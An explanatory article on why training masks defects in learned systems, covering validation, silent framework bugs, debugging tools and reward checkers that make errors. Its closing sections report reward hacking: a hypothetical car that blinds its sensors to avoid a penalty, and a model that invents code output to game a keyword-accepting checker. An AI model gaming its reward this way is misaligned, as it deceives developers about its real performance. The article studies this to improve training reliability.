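# How training can hide design defects in learned systems, and how such systems are validated

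## Learned systems, specifications and the meaning of validation

A learned system is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure fits to data or rewards, and only a little from rules that a person wrote. Examples include speech transcription systems, pedestrian detectors in cars and the language models behind chatbots. Developers choose the system's structure, gather its data and write its training program, and they can make a mistake in any of these steps. Training then adjusts the parameters until the scores look good, and because this can compensate for a mistake, the mistake may never show in the scores that developers watch. Most established methods for finding mistakes in programs start from a written statement of what the program must do. Learned systems usually lack one, and people disagree about what should replace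 it.

### How training sets the parameters

Take a program that has to tell pedestrians from vehicles in pictures from a car's camera. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose that other software has already cut out each object and measured one number, x, the object's height divided by its width. The program computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(wx + b)))

and treats p as the probability that the object is a pedestrian. The parameters are w and b. Nobody picks their values. Both start at zero, which gives p = 0.5 for every object.

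Training needs examples labelled with the right answers. This illustration uses two: a pedestrian with x = 2.5 and a car with x = 0.5. Training also needs a loss, a number to reduce that measures how far the outputs are from the targets. A usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the right answer, averaged over the examples. At the start it is 0.693. The gradient measures how the loss changes as each parameter changes. For w it is the average of (p − y)x, here −0.5, and for b it is the average of (p − y), here 0, where y is 1 for a pedestrian and 0 for a vehicle. A gradient step moves each parameter against its gradient. With a step size of 1, w becomes 0.5, b stays at 0, and the loss falls to 0.539. The pedestrian now gets p = 0.78. The car's p should fall but rises from 0.5 to 0.56, because the step follows the gradient of the average loss, not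 the loss on each example. The car's p doesn't drop below 0.5 until the fourth step.

A large network has billions of parameters and works directly from pixels, but its training loop is the same. The loop does not show how well the program will do on pictures outside the training set. *Learning Machine Learning*, a column for computing professionals in Communications of the ACM, advises experimenting with such inputs and letting trust build slowly. In the standard experiment, a held-out test, developers keep some labelled examples out of training and count the program's errors on them afterwards. Most projects hold out two sets, a validation set and a test set. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines the "validation set" as the one developers use to choose design options and hyperparameters, which are settings (such as the step size) that the loop does not adjust. Developers should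 not use the test set to make any choices. For safety-critical uses, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives the test set to a separate quality team, and the developers never see it.

Reinforcement learning requires a way to score outputs, not a set of correct answers. The program produces several outputs for one task, a reward checker (a program or model that scores outputs, which papers often call a verifier) grades them, and the training step makes the high-scoring outputs more probable. For example, a language model might write eight answers to a mathematics problem, and the checker might give 1 to two of them and 0 to the other six, for an average of 0.25. In a common version of the method, the training step weights each answer by how far its score is from the average, so it makes each successful answer more probable with weight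 0.75 and each failed one less probable with weight 0.25. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the score, whether or not the score measures what the developers wanted.

### The conventional route, and some terms

*Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) gives the contrasting example of an ordinary function that computes tax deductions from a person's income and expenses. The function's description refers to the part of the US tax code that defines the calculation. One programmer turns that text into code, another can use the function without seeing the code, and a tester can work out the correct answer from the same text.

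Safety-critical industries formalise this. Carmakers have ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, which uses a V-shaped model of development. Engineers work down the left arm of the V from safety requirements to architecture to the design of single units. They then work up the right arm, testing the units and then the assembled software against the matching level on the left. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) points out that the left arm assumes each component's behaviour has been fully specified. Only then can a safety argument trace the code back through design and requirements to the hazard that the code guards against. Aviation, with its own rules on coverage and traceability, makes the same assumption. When a test fails in such a project, engineers can see which behaviour broke and repair the lines responsible. According to *testing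 ml*, developers who have just trained a model get an evaluation report with a metric on a validation set and some plots. If accuracy has fallen by a point, they cannot trace the drop to a single parameter.

A specification states what a system must do, precisely enough to judge its output right or wrong. In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) separate the description of the task from the description of how to check a solution. The instruction "solve x³ − x = 0" provides both, since anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. This substitution is an oracle, the testers' term for any procedure that determines whether an output is correct. For a photograph of a street, the oracle is usually a person looking at it.

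A design defect is a mistake in the goal, data, architecture or training program that makes the system differ from what its designers intended. A wrong answer is not in itself a defect. As Kästner says, nobody expects a learned model to be right on every input, and even a well-designed detector will misread some pictures. This makes defects hard to find, because according to Salay and colleagues, a fault in a learned component can only raise its error rate. Engineers therefore have no crash to investigate and must notice a rise in errors that they already expect to some degree.

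Verification checks that a system meets its specification. Validation checks that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed verification as the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats these questions. NASA's guidance for systems engineers defines verification as proof that the product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements. A pedestrian detector could pass verification against a requirement to find adults in daylight but fail validation in a town where children walk to school before sunrise.

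The "validation set" of machine learning does neither job. It is tuning data, and a good score on it is weak evidence of fitness for use because the developers chose the settings that produced that score. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asks manufacturers not to call training and tuning "validation" in their submissions. It reserves the word for objective evidence that a device can consistently fulfil the requirements of a specific intended use. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency listed completing it among its priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Practitioners in *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) used the word differently.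 They said that in data-driven companies, validating a system means measuring whether it changes the company's key metrics, typically by giving some users the new version and others the old.

### Why the specification is missing

Kästner compares the tax function with one that returns the text spoken in an audio file. One line is enough to describe the task, but it does not settle when an implementation would count as correct, or even as good enough. He argues that developers use machine learning precisely where they do not know how to specify the function. Salay and colleagues ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be, since any driver can recognise one but nobody can write down the rule. They cite evidence that rules capture human categories only in part and that people also need examples, and they take seriously the idea that such functions are "inherently unspecifiable".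 If so, even a more careful team could not have written the missing specification, and that is why developers use a learned system at all.

Engineers can still specify parts of what a learned system should do. Salay and colleagues give the example that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, which a program can use to reject some false detections. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions, for which the engineers wrote down nine properties. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Robustness can also be defined exactly: for every input x within a distance ε of a given input x̂, the output f(x) must lie within δ of f(x̂). Software can sometimes prove that a network meets such specifications,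 but they cover little of what the network should do. A classifier that calls everything a vehicle, for example, is perfectly robust. A property should also hold over the inputs that the network will actually meet, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases these inputs have no precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute is a small region around each training example.

Kästner doubts that ordinary software is so different from learned systems. Comprehensive formal specifications are rare there too, engineers routinely work from vague or incomplete text, and they have long built safe systems out of unreliable components. Stoica and colleagues likewise concede that nearly all specifications contain some ambiguity. The V-model is therefore too tidy even for ordinary software, but a difference remains in how ambiguity can be resolved. When two people disagree over a vague requirement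 for a tax program, they can agree on what it means, write that down and change a line of code. When they disagree over whether a reflection in a shop window counts as a pedestrian, they can agree on the label for that picture, but they have to test the retrained system to find out what it will do with the next reflection.

### Data in place of documents

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, proposed to let data do the work of the missing documents. The three worked at DENSO, a maker of car parts, and wanted learned components to fit the usual sequence of requirement, design and verification. In common practice a team collects one pool of data and divides it into training and test sets. The two sets then resemble each other, but how either relates to the road is unknown. Under the proposal the test data become the requirements specification.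 Developer and customer agree at the outset which conditions the test data must cover, in what proportions, and how well the system must do in each. Their worked example concerns pedestrians and vehicles:

| Condition | Share of test data | Pedestrians recognised | Vehicles recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine, night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy, day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
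| Rainy, night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

The targets differ because priorities change with the conditions, with many pedestrians on a fine day and many vehicles on a rainy night. Separate targets can also reveal a weakness that a single accuracy figure would hide. If pedestrians are spread over the conditions in the same proportions as the test data, the table's targets amount to detecting 88% of them overall. A detector that finds 95% by day and 77.5% by night also reaches 88%, so it would meet a single overall target even though it fails both night-time rows of the table.

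The training data become the design specification, because engineers cannot design millions of parameters directly but can choose the data they are fitted to. They can find where the model is weak, collect or generate more examples of that kind, and train it again. They should also record the model structure, settings and random seeds so that others can repeat the training.

Other papers propose similar compromises. For ISO 26262, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) proposes that engineers write the strongest partial specification of behaviour they can, plus a specification of the data sets. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) says that the data used in supervised learning "could be considered as detailed requirements".

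The proposal usefully makes the customer's expectations explicit, but it gives no criterion for when the test data are complete. One catalogue of hazards for computer vision that Kuwajima and colleagues cite has 1,469 entries, and their combinations quickly become too numerous for any data collection effort to cover. Road conditions also change after the test set is fixed, so a system can keep meeting its specification while getting worse at its job. Rare cases may never appear in the data. Robustness needs separate checks, and Kuwajima and colleagues knew of no accepted procedure for designing training data. Some of these problems persisted. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), six interviewees complained that they had no requirements on the variety of data and no criteria for completeness. The more basic problem is that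 a list of examples, however long, settles only the cases on the list, whereas a general rule, such as a provision in the tax code, also covers cases its drafters never imagined.

### Where a defect can sit

Salay and colleagues identify faults specific to learned components, including faults in the network's layout, the learning algorithm, the training set and the reward. A defect is masked when it does not show up in the scores that developers watch, so masking depends on how the defect relates to those scores.

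Training can compensate for some defects in the code that prepares the inputs, the architecture or the training program. Suppose the measuring software in the pedestrian example has a bug that halves every height. Every x is half what it should be, but training can settle on a w twice as large, which leaves the answers unchanged. The held-out test correctly shows that the classifier works. If someone later repaired the measuring software without retraining the classifier, it would start to fail.

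When the defect is in the goal, however, better training produces a worse result. Salay and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that loses reward for coming too close to other cars and learns to exploit its sensors so that they no longer register how close it is. The car then avoids the penalty without keeping a safe distance.

Finally, a flaw in the data can go undetected when training and testing draw on the same collection. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) recounts that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, developers of programs to detect the disease in chest scans took their healthy comparison cases from a common data set of children's scans. The resulting programs distinguished adults from children. Test scans held out from the same collection would have had the same flaw, so a program could have scored very well on them without having learned anything about Covid.

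## How training compensates for faults in code and data processing

The bug that halved every height in the pedestrian example did no harm, because training settled on a weight twice as large. The same reasoning covers many other faults that are present while training runs. It takes four steps:

1. Training computes its gradients by running the program as it stands, fault included. Every step therefore lowers the loss of the faulty program.
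2. If training goes well, the loss approaches L_fault, the lowest value that the faulty program can reach with any parameters. A correct program would have approached some other value, L_correct.
3. The fault shows in the loss only as the gap L_fault − L_correct. If a change of parameters can undo the fault exactly, there is no gap.
4. Developers see L_fault but rarely know L_correct, because they would need a program without the fault to measure it. They notice a gap only when it is larger than their uncertainty about what loss to expect.

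The argument also applies to held-out scores if the held-out examples pass through the same faulty code. It assumes that training gets close to the lowest reachable loss and that the fault does not distort the measurement of the loss, and either assumption can fail.

### A fault that one weight can undo

The smallest complete example is a straight line through the origin. Least squares chooses the weight w that minimises Σ(y − wx)², which gives w = Σxy / Σx². Suppose a bug multiplies every x by c before the fit. The fitted weight becomes

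v = Σ(cx)y / Σ(cx)² = w/c

and the prediction is v · cx = wx, the same as before for every example. No score that depends only on the predictions can reveal the bug.

Many training programs also add a penalty on large weights. In ridge regression the penalty is λv², and it breaks the exact cancellation, because a program with shrunken inputs needs a larger weight and pays more for it. The effective slope, meaning the change in the prediction per unit of the true x, is now

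cv = w · c²Σx² / (c²Σx² + λ).

With λ = 1 and Σx² = 100, this is 0.990w for the correct program (c = 1) and 0.962w when the bug halves the inputs (c = 0.5). The bug now affects the predictions, but only slightly. Suppose there are 100 examples, w is 1, and the y values scatter around the line with a variance of 1. The sum of squared errors is then about 100. The bug adds about 0.14 to it, while a fresh sample of 100 examples would typically shift it by about 14.

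Compensation can also take time. Suppose the line is fitted without the penalty, by gradient descent from zero, and the step size is chosen so that each step halves the remaining error in the slope when the inputs are correct. With halved inputs, the same step size removes only an eighth of the remaining error at each step. After ten steps, the correct program has reached a slope of 0.999w and the faulty one 0.737w. The faulty program needs 52 steps to reach 0.999w. Someone who compared the two learning curves would see the bug at once, but a developer normally has only one of them.

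Correcting the units without refitting the weight makes the ridge model much less accurate. The slope of its predictions goes from less than 4% below the true slope to about 1.92 times the true slope.

### Faults that networks learn around

A large network can compensate for faults much more complicated than a constant factor. In the blog post *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes that training "fails silently" and gives an example from data augmentation, the common practice of enlarging a training set with altered copies of its pictures. Suppose the task is to say whether a pedestrian is on the left or the right. Mirroring a picture moves the pedestrian to the other side, so the program must also swap the label. If the developer forgets to include the swap, every mirrored copy has the wrong label. Karpathy says the network can still work "pretty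 well", because it can learn to detect mirrored pictures and reverse its answers for them.

Back-to-front lettering or traffic on the wrong side of the road would reveal that a street scene had been mirrored. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of pictures contain such a cue, that training mirrors half of all pictures, and that pedestrians are equally common on both sides. The network can learn the right answer for ordinary pictures that contain a cue. In the other 5%, each scene appears equally often with either label, so the network can do no better than chance. Accuracy on a test set of ordinary pictures could then reach 97.5%, which looks respectable to a developer who has never seen the corrected program. But the network might put a pedestrian on the wrong side if the picture included an ambulance with its name in mirror writing on the front.

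Karpathy gives several other cases. Some programmers reshape an array incorrectly, which mixes data from different examples in a batch, and the network typically learns to ignore the data that doesn't belong. Others limit the loss when they mean to limit the size of the gradients, so training ignores the most unusual examples. In his experience, a misconfigured network usually still trains but works a bit worse than it should. In one of his examples, however, an off-by-one mistake gives a model the item it is supposed to predict, so the loss looks better than it should. These cases come from one practitioner's experience, and he gives no count of how often they happen.

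For *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) reviewed 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, the part of Google's TensorFlow library that most users work with. They found 77 reproducible bugs that caused wrong behaviour without a crash or an error message. About 30% were wrong calculations, 21% wrong parameter settings, 20% misleading messages and 13% faults in saving or reloading a model. The rest affected array shapes, speed, memory use or the structure of the network.

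Only some of these bugs involve compensation. In one, a user set the step size to zero partway through training, but the parameters kept changing because the library had kept the old value. A run with such a bug can still reach a low loss through updates that nobody intended. In another, a model's accuracy dropped from 100% to 50% after the user saved and reloaded it. Training had already ended, so it could not compensate, and repeating the test after reloading would have revealed the drop. In a third, the library computed the gradients correctly but misreported the average loss. For a batch of two examples with an average loss of 10 and a batch of one example with a loss of 9, it reported 9.5 instead of 9.67.

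Such bugs can survive for years in code that many people use. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, had language models study old bug reports and write tests for similar functions elsewhere in PyTorch, another widely used library. The tests found 31 unreported silent bugs, 74% of them more than three years old. A common automatic test, which runs the same function on an ordinary processor and on a GPU (the chip that does most of the arithmetic in training) and compares the results, would have missed 96% of the 31 because both gave the same wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues divide silent bugs into nine kinds and find that eight have no general oracle, so a tester must work out the right answer case by case.

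These catalogues include only bugs that somebody noticed, and Tambon and colleagues also required that the library's developers had acknowledged and fixed each one. The counts therefore can't be used to estimate how many faults training hides completely.

### Unequal copies in a large language model

The same bias applies to the 88 silent errors that Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, collected from bug reports, forums and two industrial reports. They traced 32% to the user's own code, 32% to the training framework, 12% to mathematical operations, 12% to hardware, 8% to compilers and 4% to other causes. In one of the data-processing errors they studied, several data-loading processes used the same random seed and all fetched the same examples. In a later case, a routine that prepared pictures for a model called Pixtral passed on only the first item of each batch.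 The examples that reach training in such cases are valid, so the loss can keep falling.

The main case is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, the run used 384 GPUs for about three and a half months in 2022, or roughly a million GPU-hours.

BLOOM was too large to fit on one GPU, so the software split its large layers over several. Each GPU kept a full copy of the small normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers that pass between the large layers. These copies started out identical and would stay identical only if they all received the same updates. BLOOM's developers used gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a set size so that one bad batch cannot change the parameters too much. A bug in DeepSpeed, the library that applied the updates, clipped the gradients of the normalisation layers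 on the first GPU only. Whenever clipping took effect, the first copy received a different update from the others, and the copies drifted apart.

Nothing crashed, and the loss looked normal. The masking argument may explain this. The gradients were computed from the network as it ran, including the unequal copies, so each GPU's share of the large layers could adjust to the copy on that GPU. The damage appears when someone merges the parts into a single file, either to use the model or to continue training on a different arrangement of GPUs, because the file holds only one copy of each normalisation layer. Merging has the same effect as correcting the units in the least-squares example. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model and found that merging raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 training steps and by 4.7% after 4,000. The BLOOM team noticed the bug after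 10 days, while investigating a different one, and needed nine more days to merge the weights and limit the damage.

A simple check that the copies were equal would have caught the bug. Jiang and colleagues built a tool, TrainCheck, that finds such rules automatically. It records short runs of well-tested sample programs and looks for regularities, such as two variables that always match or a function call that always changes the parameters. It keeps a rule only if it can also work out the conditions under which the rule holds. For BLOOM, the rule is that parameters the software has not split must have the same values on every GPU, and TrainCheck could infer this from a run on two GPUs. When the team reproduced the bug, clipping began in the second training step and TrainCheck reported the problem in the third. A difference of 0.00000001 in a single value triggers a report.

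Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors that they had reproduced. It caught 18, each within one step of the moment the fault took effect. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient size for spikes, stalls and outliers caught two between them, and in both cases the model had stopped learning altogether. This is good evidence for the masking argument, since faults that were obvious in single operations were nearly invisible in the scores. The result probably overstates TrainCheck's performance, though, because the errors had already been diagnosed and the rules came from sample programs for the matching library. When the team took the rules from five randomly chosen tutorial programs instead, TrainCheck caught on average 76% of the errors that it could catch at all. The false alarm rate was below 2% with rules from five or six suitable sample programs,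 but a real bug hunt with rules from only one produced 100 reports, of which 48 were irrelevant.

### Comparing two runs bit by bit

Many faults break no rule that a tool could learn from sample programs, so engineers compare the suspect run with another that should do the same computation, usually by overlaying their loss curves. This can be slow. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Megatron-LM, a framework for training language models on many GPUs, that looked up the wrong word vectors. The loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ by 3% from that of a correct run. The paper's tool compares the numbers inside the network with those from a trusted single-GPU version and estimates how much of any difference rounding could explain. It found 11 known bugs and three new ones.

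A small enough error can go unnoticed within that allowance for rounding. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes such an error at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. An alarm on the gradient size went off after more than 3,000 steps of a run on about a thousand GPUs. Experts spent five days repeating experiments, switching settings and swapping kernels (the small programs that run on a GPU) without finding the cause. It was a race condition, a fault whose effect depends on timing, in the kernel that computes gradients for the table of word vectors. The faulty code had been in PyTorch for seven years. It corrupted a few rows of the table on one GPU when the input had certain rare patterns. The loss was identical to that of a correct run at step 3,080, and at step 3,081 it differed by 0.00001 on a loss of roughly 4.4, about two parts in a million. By the time the loss curves visibly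 separated, most GPUs held wrong numbers. When the engineers reran the job, the symptoms appeared at other steps and in other layers.

OpGuard, the tool that found the cause, requires every bit to match, with no allowance for rounding. Two correct runs can differ because computers round their sums, so the order of addition affects the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 comes to 1.00 from left to right, but to 1.01 if the two small numbers are added first. OpGuard therefore holds constant whatever may vary between correct runs, including the random seeds, the order of the examples, the choice of library kernels and the order in which GPUs combine their partial sums. It does not control timing, on the grounds that a correct kernel gives the same result whatever the timing.

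The comparison begins with a short trial run to find points that both programs pass through, such as the input and output of each attention layer. At each point, OpGuard uses XOR to combine all the bits of the numbers into a 32-bit fingerprint, which changes if any single bit flips. OpGuard then lines up the two logs, allowing for operations that one program merges or reorders, and reports the first place where they differ. Engineers can start their search there, since all the matched points before it agree. The usual mode slows training by 25% to 45%, whereas saving all the numbers in full would slow it about 3,000-fold. The fingerprint can miss errors because it stays the same if two rows of a table change places, and two identical errors cancel out.

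ByteDance's engineers have used OpGuard on 20 production failures that simpler methods had not resolved. For 11 of them they had reliable records of how long the search took by hand. Five of these show the range:

| What engineers saw | Cause | Search by hand | With OpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss drifts after about step 3,080 | Race in the word-vector kernel | 5 days | 15 minutes |
| Arrays of mismatched shape, on one pool of machines | Hardware flipped one bit and sent a token to the wrong part of the network | 14 days | 30 minutes |
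| Training diverges after a restart | A name clash reset the optimiser's step counter to zero | 3 days | 5 minutes |
| Loss differs when the program moves data off the GPU to save memory | Transfer and computation out of order | 2 days | 20 minutes |
| Tokens go to different parts of the network than in another framework | The two frameworks used different histogram settings | 4 hours | 5 minutes |

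The last two columns measure different things. The time by hand runs from when a ticket was opened to when a fix was proposed. The OpGuard time is the engineers' estimate of how long they took to open the tool, look at the first mismatch and confirm it, and excludes replaying the training run. The saving is probably still large, because the team had already spent days on many of these cases without finding the cause.

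Two runs can also differ without either being wrong. In several of the 20 cases, the results differed because the two implementations rounded at different points or added numbers in a different order. Someone then has to decide which version the team wanted, or whether the difference matters.

Exact comparison works as a routine precaution too. *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), from Argonne National Laboratory in the US, describes a team at the lab that maintains its own version of a public training framework and merged outside changes into it 46 times in seven weeks. After each merge, the team does a 50-step test run, in which the loss, gradient size and peak memory use must exactly match a stored baseline. If anything differs, the team searches the new changes for the cause before using them.

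### Chips that compute wrongly

Correct code can still give wrong results on a faulty chip. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that monitored ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. Training programs often compute the same result twice, because recomputing it can save the memory needed to store it. One AEGIS check compares the two results, which should agree bit for bit. Another checks that the row sums of a matrix product AB equal A times the row sums of B. If the two sides differ by more than rounding would explain, AEGIS repeats part of the calculation and compares the outcomes.

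AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of the incidents caused a visible failure in training. At that average rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would run into one about every eight days. The faults are erratic. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times on one bad GPU, and the loss diverged once. The manufacturer's diagnostics, which take hours, caught only two of eight faulty machines. But all eight had passed stress tests before joining the cluster, so they were bound to be hard to catch. OpGuard's monitoring mode has flagged 21 machines that had passed the manufacturers' checks.

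Training masks these errors differently from the one in the BLOOM case. The parameters cannot adapt to an intermittent error, but the correct steps that follow a bad one can pull them back towards a low loss. It is hard to tell from a count of incidents how much the errors affect the finished model. AEGIS also does not catch every fault. Other methods later found one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred outside the part of the network that AEGIS checks.

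### Faults that show, and compensation that does no harm

Many faults do visibly disrupt training. BLOOM's developers saw the loss explode repeatedly while using one 16-bit number format, and they stabilized it by changing the format and clipping the gradients. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates a language model's answers while another computes the updates. *Defeating the trainer-generator* describes how rounding differences between the two programs can corrupt the gradient and prevent training from converging.

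Whether a fault shows can depend on the rest of the program. DeepSpeed's *Fix bf16 gradient norm divergence with ZeRO stage 0* repairs a bug that divided gradients by 65,536. With such a bug, plain gradient descent would almost stop learning. But Adam, a very common optimiser, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so a constant factor cancels out unless the gradients become tiny. Developers can also miss a visible symptom. Jiang and colleagues, the TrainCheck team, report that the loss of BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, was flat for seven days before its developers noticed.

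The masking argument therefore applies only to faults that still let the program learn nearly the same outputs in the training time available. A bug that stops every parameter from updating prevents this, and it shows up in the ordinary loss curve.

Some compensation is harmless. Developers often rescale inputs on purpose, and a mistaken factor of 0.5 that is present during both training and use amounts to a choice of unit. It counts as a design defect only because nobody intended it. Correcting the factor later could still cause errors in the trained network. Developers can prevent this by retraining after every change to the input code, though each change then requires another training run. They can also find and fix some faults before training with simple checks, such as testing whether the network can fit two examples perfectly.

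### What an exact check needs

All these tools compare a computation with a substitute for the missing specification: a second run, a rule from a sample program, or a repeat of the same sum. The comparison is only as reliable as that substitute. In the example of the mirrored pictures, if both runs use the code that fails to swap the labels, their results are identical bit for bit, and the comparison doesn't reveal the mistake. To expose it, an engineer would need a reference that prepares the data correctly, and someone who had one would probably have found the mistake already.

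Replaying the same program works well for finding races and faulty chips, because their errors do not repeat exactly. Finding a mistake that happens identically every time requires a reference with different code, such as an earlier version or another framework, and even then the two may share the library that contains the bug. OpGuard also requires the model to receive the same inputs in both runs. In one open-source case, a new version of a library miscalculated the positions of image patches before the model started, so Zhou and colleagues could locate only the first affected operation inside the model. A matching replay does not rule out a fault either. One hardware fault appeared in a run on 1,024 machines and vanished in a replay on 512, because the smaller run left out the broken machine.

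TrainCheck missed two faults, which show a similar limit. In one, the program miscounted its training steps and stopped too early, although every step it took was correct. In the other, the routine that saves the model lost some of the weights. The tool also does not cover poor choices of settings such as step size, which break no rule.

The largest gap in bitwise comparison is that it usually misses a wrong training objective. It verifies that a program performs the same computation as its reference, and a team that has chosen the wrong objective will usually have used it in both programs. If a reward checker gives full marks to wrong answers, training makes those answers more probable even when every gradient is correct to the last bit.

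## How models improve under a faulty reward

A reward checker that accepts some wrong answers or rejects some right ones can stay in use for a long time, because the checker produces the score that developers watch during training. Often that score rises because the model is improving, though more slowly than it would with a correct checker. In other cases, the score rises while the model gets worse.

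Two numbers describe how often a checker makes mistakes. The false-positive rate, a, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The false-negative rate, b, is the share of right answers that it rejects. If accepted answers score 1 and rejected ones 0, a right answer scores 1 − b on average and a wrong one scores a. The expected gap between them is

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use this quantity, known as Youden's index (J), to predict how training will go. A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that scores answers at random has J = 0. If J is negative, the checker is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one, and training makes the model worse.

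A checker with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3 has J = 0.6. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and four are right. A perfect checker gives the right answers a score of 1 and the wrong ones 0. After subtracting the mean of 0.5, the training step weights each right answer by +0.5 and each wrong one by −0.5. With the faulty checker, right answers score 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.1, with a mean of 0.4. The expected weights are then +0.3 and −0.3, so the training signal has the same direction but 60% of the strength.

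The factor is the same for any mix of answers. If a share s of them is right, the expected mean score is a + Js. Subtracting this mean leaves an average of J(1 − s) for a right answer and −Js for a wrong one, compared with 1 − s and −s under a perfect checker. In a single group of eight, the faulty checker could by chance give the wrong answers a higher mean score than the right ones. With four right answers and these error rates, this happens in fewer than 1% of groups, and the means tie in another 4%.

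The expression a + Js also gives the curve that developers see. If the model goes from 20% right answers to 90%, the average score from this checker rises from 0.22 to 0.64. A correct checker would produce the same curve for a model that went from 22% right answers to 64%, so developers cannot detect the fault from the curve alone.

Real checkers have error rates of this size. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of reward errors published up to September 2026. Programs that compare a mathematical answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting right answers, for example because they do not recognise 0.5 as 1/2. On MATH-500, a common test of 500 competition-style problems, one such program rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6%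 of wrong ones, giving a J of about 0.50. Settings also matter, since four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

### Random errors

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known demonstration that models can improve despite such errors. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 57,000 mathematics problems. For a random 40% of the questions, they inverted every score, so that wrong answers got 1 and right answers got 0. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% when all the scores were correct. Inverting 40% of the scores gives a = b = 0.4 and J = 0.2, so the formula correctly predicts that the model would improve. When 50% of the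 scores were inverted, J was 0 and training failed.

Lv and colleagues suspected that a response with a wrong final answer could still contain reasoning worth rewarding. To test this, they stopped checking final answers and gave the model 0.025 points each time it used one of 40 phrases such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21% and later fell because the model kept reopening problems it had already solved until it ran out of space. The experiment supports their explanation, but it makes the first result weaker evidence about faulty checkers. If a model can reach 70.21% with a reward that ignores the final answer, then most of the rise to 72.02% may not have depended on the 60% of questions with correct scores.

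Other models and training set-ups tolerate less error. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues inverted the scores for 30% of questions, even though J was 0.4. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study in which flipping the scores of 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In another study, random flips lowered it by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model and the error rate, though the training settings may have caused part of the loss. The kind of error also matters. When Rad and colleagues trained models to write code at J = 0.3, the final score was 16.0 if most errors were false negatives and 14.6 if most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with a correct checker.

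### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The derivation of J assumes that the checker's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. Many checkers instead make mistakes on answers with a particular feature, such as a format or a word. Training can make that feature more common, which changes a and b.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied training under a faulty reward using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can compute the correct answers, they could build a chosen error into the checker and still measure true accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, got 20.6% of the sums right before training and 85.6% after training with a correct checker. In another run, where the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model ended at 0.6%. It had learned to write Python-like code and make up the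 output, since nothing in the set-up ran the code.

The word "Certainly" did much less damage. The model learned to put it in front of an ordinary solution and reached 64.3% accuracy. Accuracy stopped rising because the training step compares each answer's score with the group's mean. Once every answer in a group contains the accepted word, they all score 1, so the mean is 1 and each answer's weight is 0. The model then learns nothing more, even though the checker reports a perfect score.

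To find out which phrases are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues measured each one's conditional advantage. This is the average, over the answers that contain the phrase, of how far their true score lies above or below the mean for the same question, in standard deviations. A positive value means that the phrase tends to appear in right answers. They then trained one model for each of 51 phrases, with a checker that accepted any answer containing it. Four of these runs show the pattern:

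| Phrase the checker accepts | Share of answers with it before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

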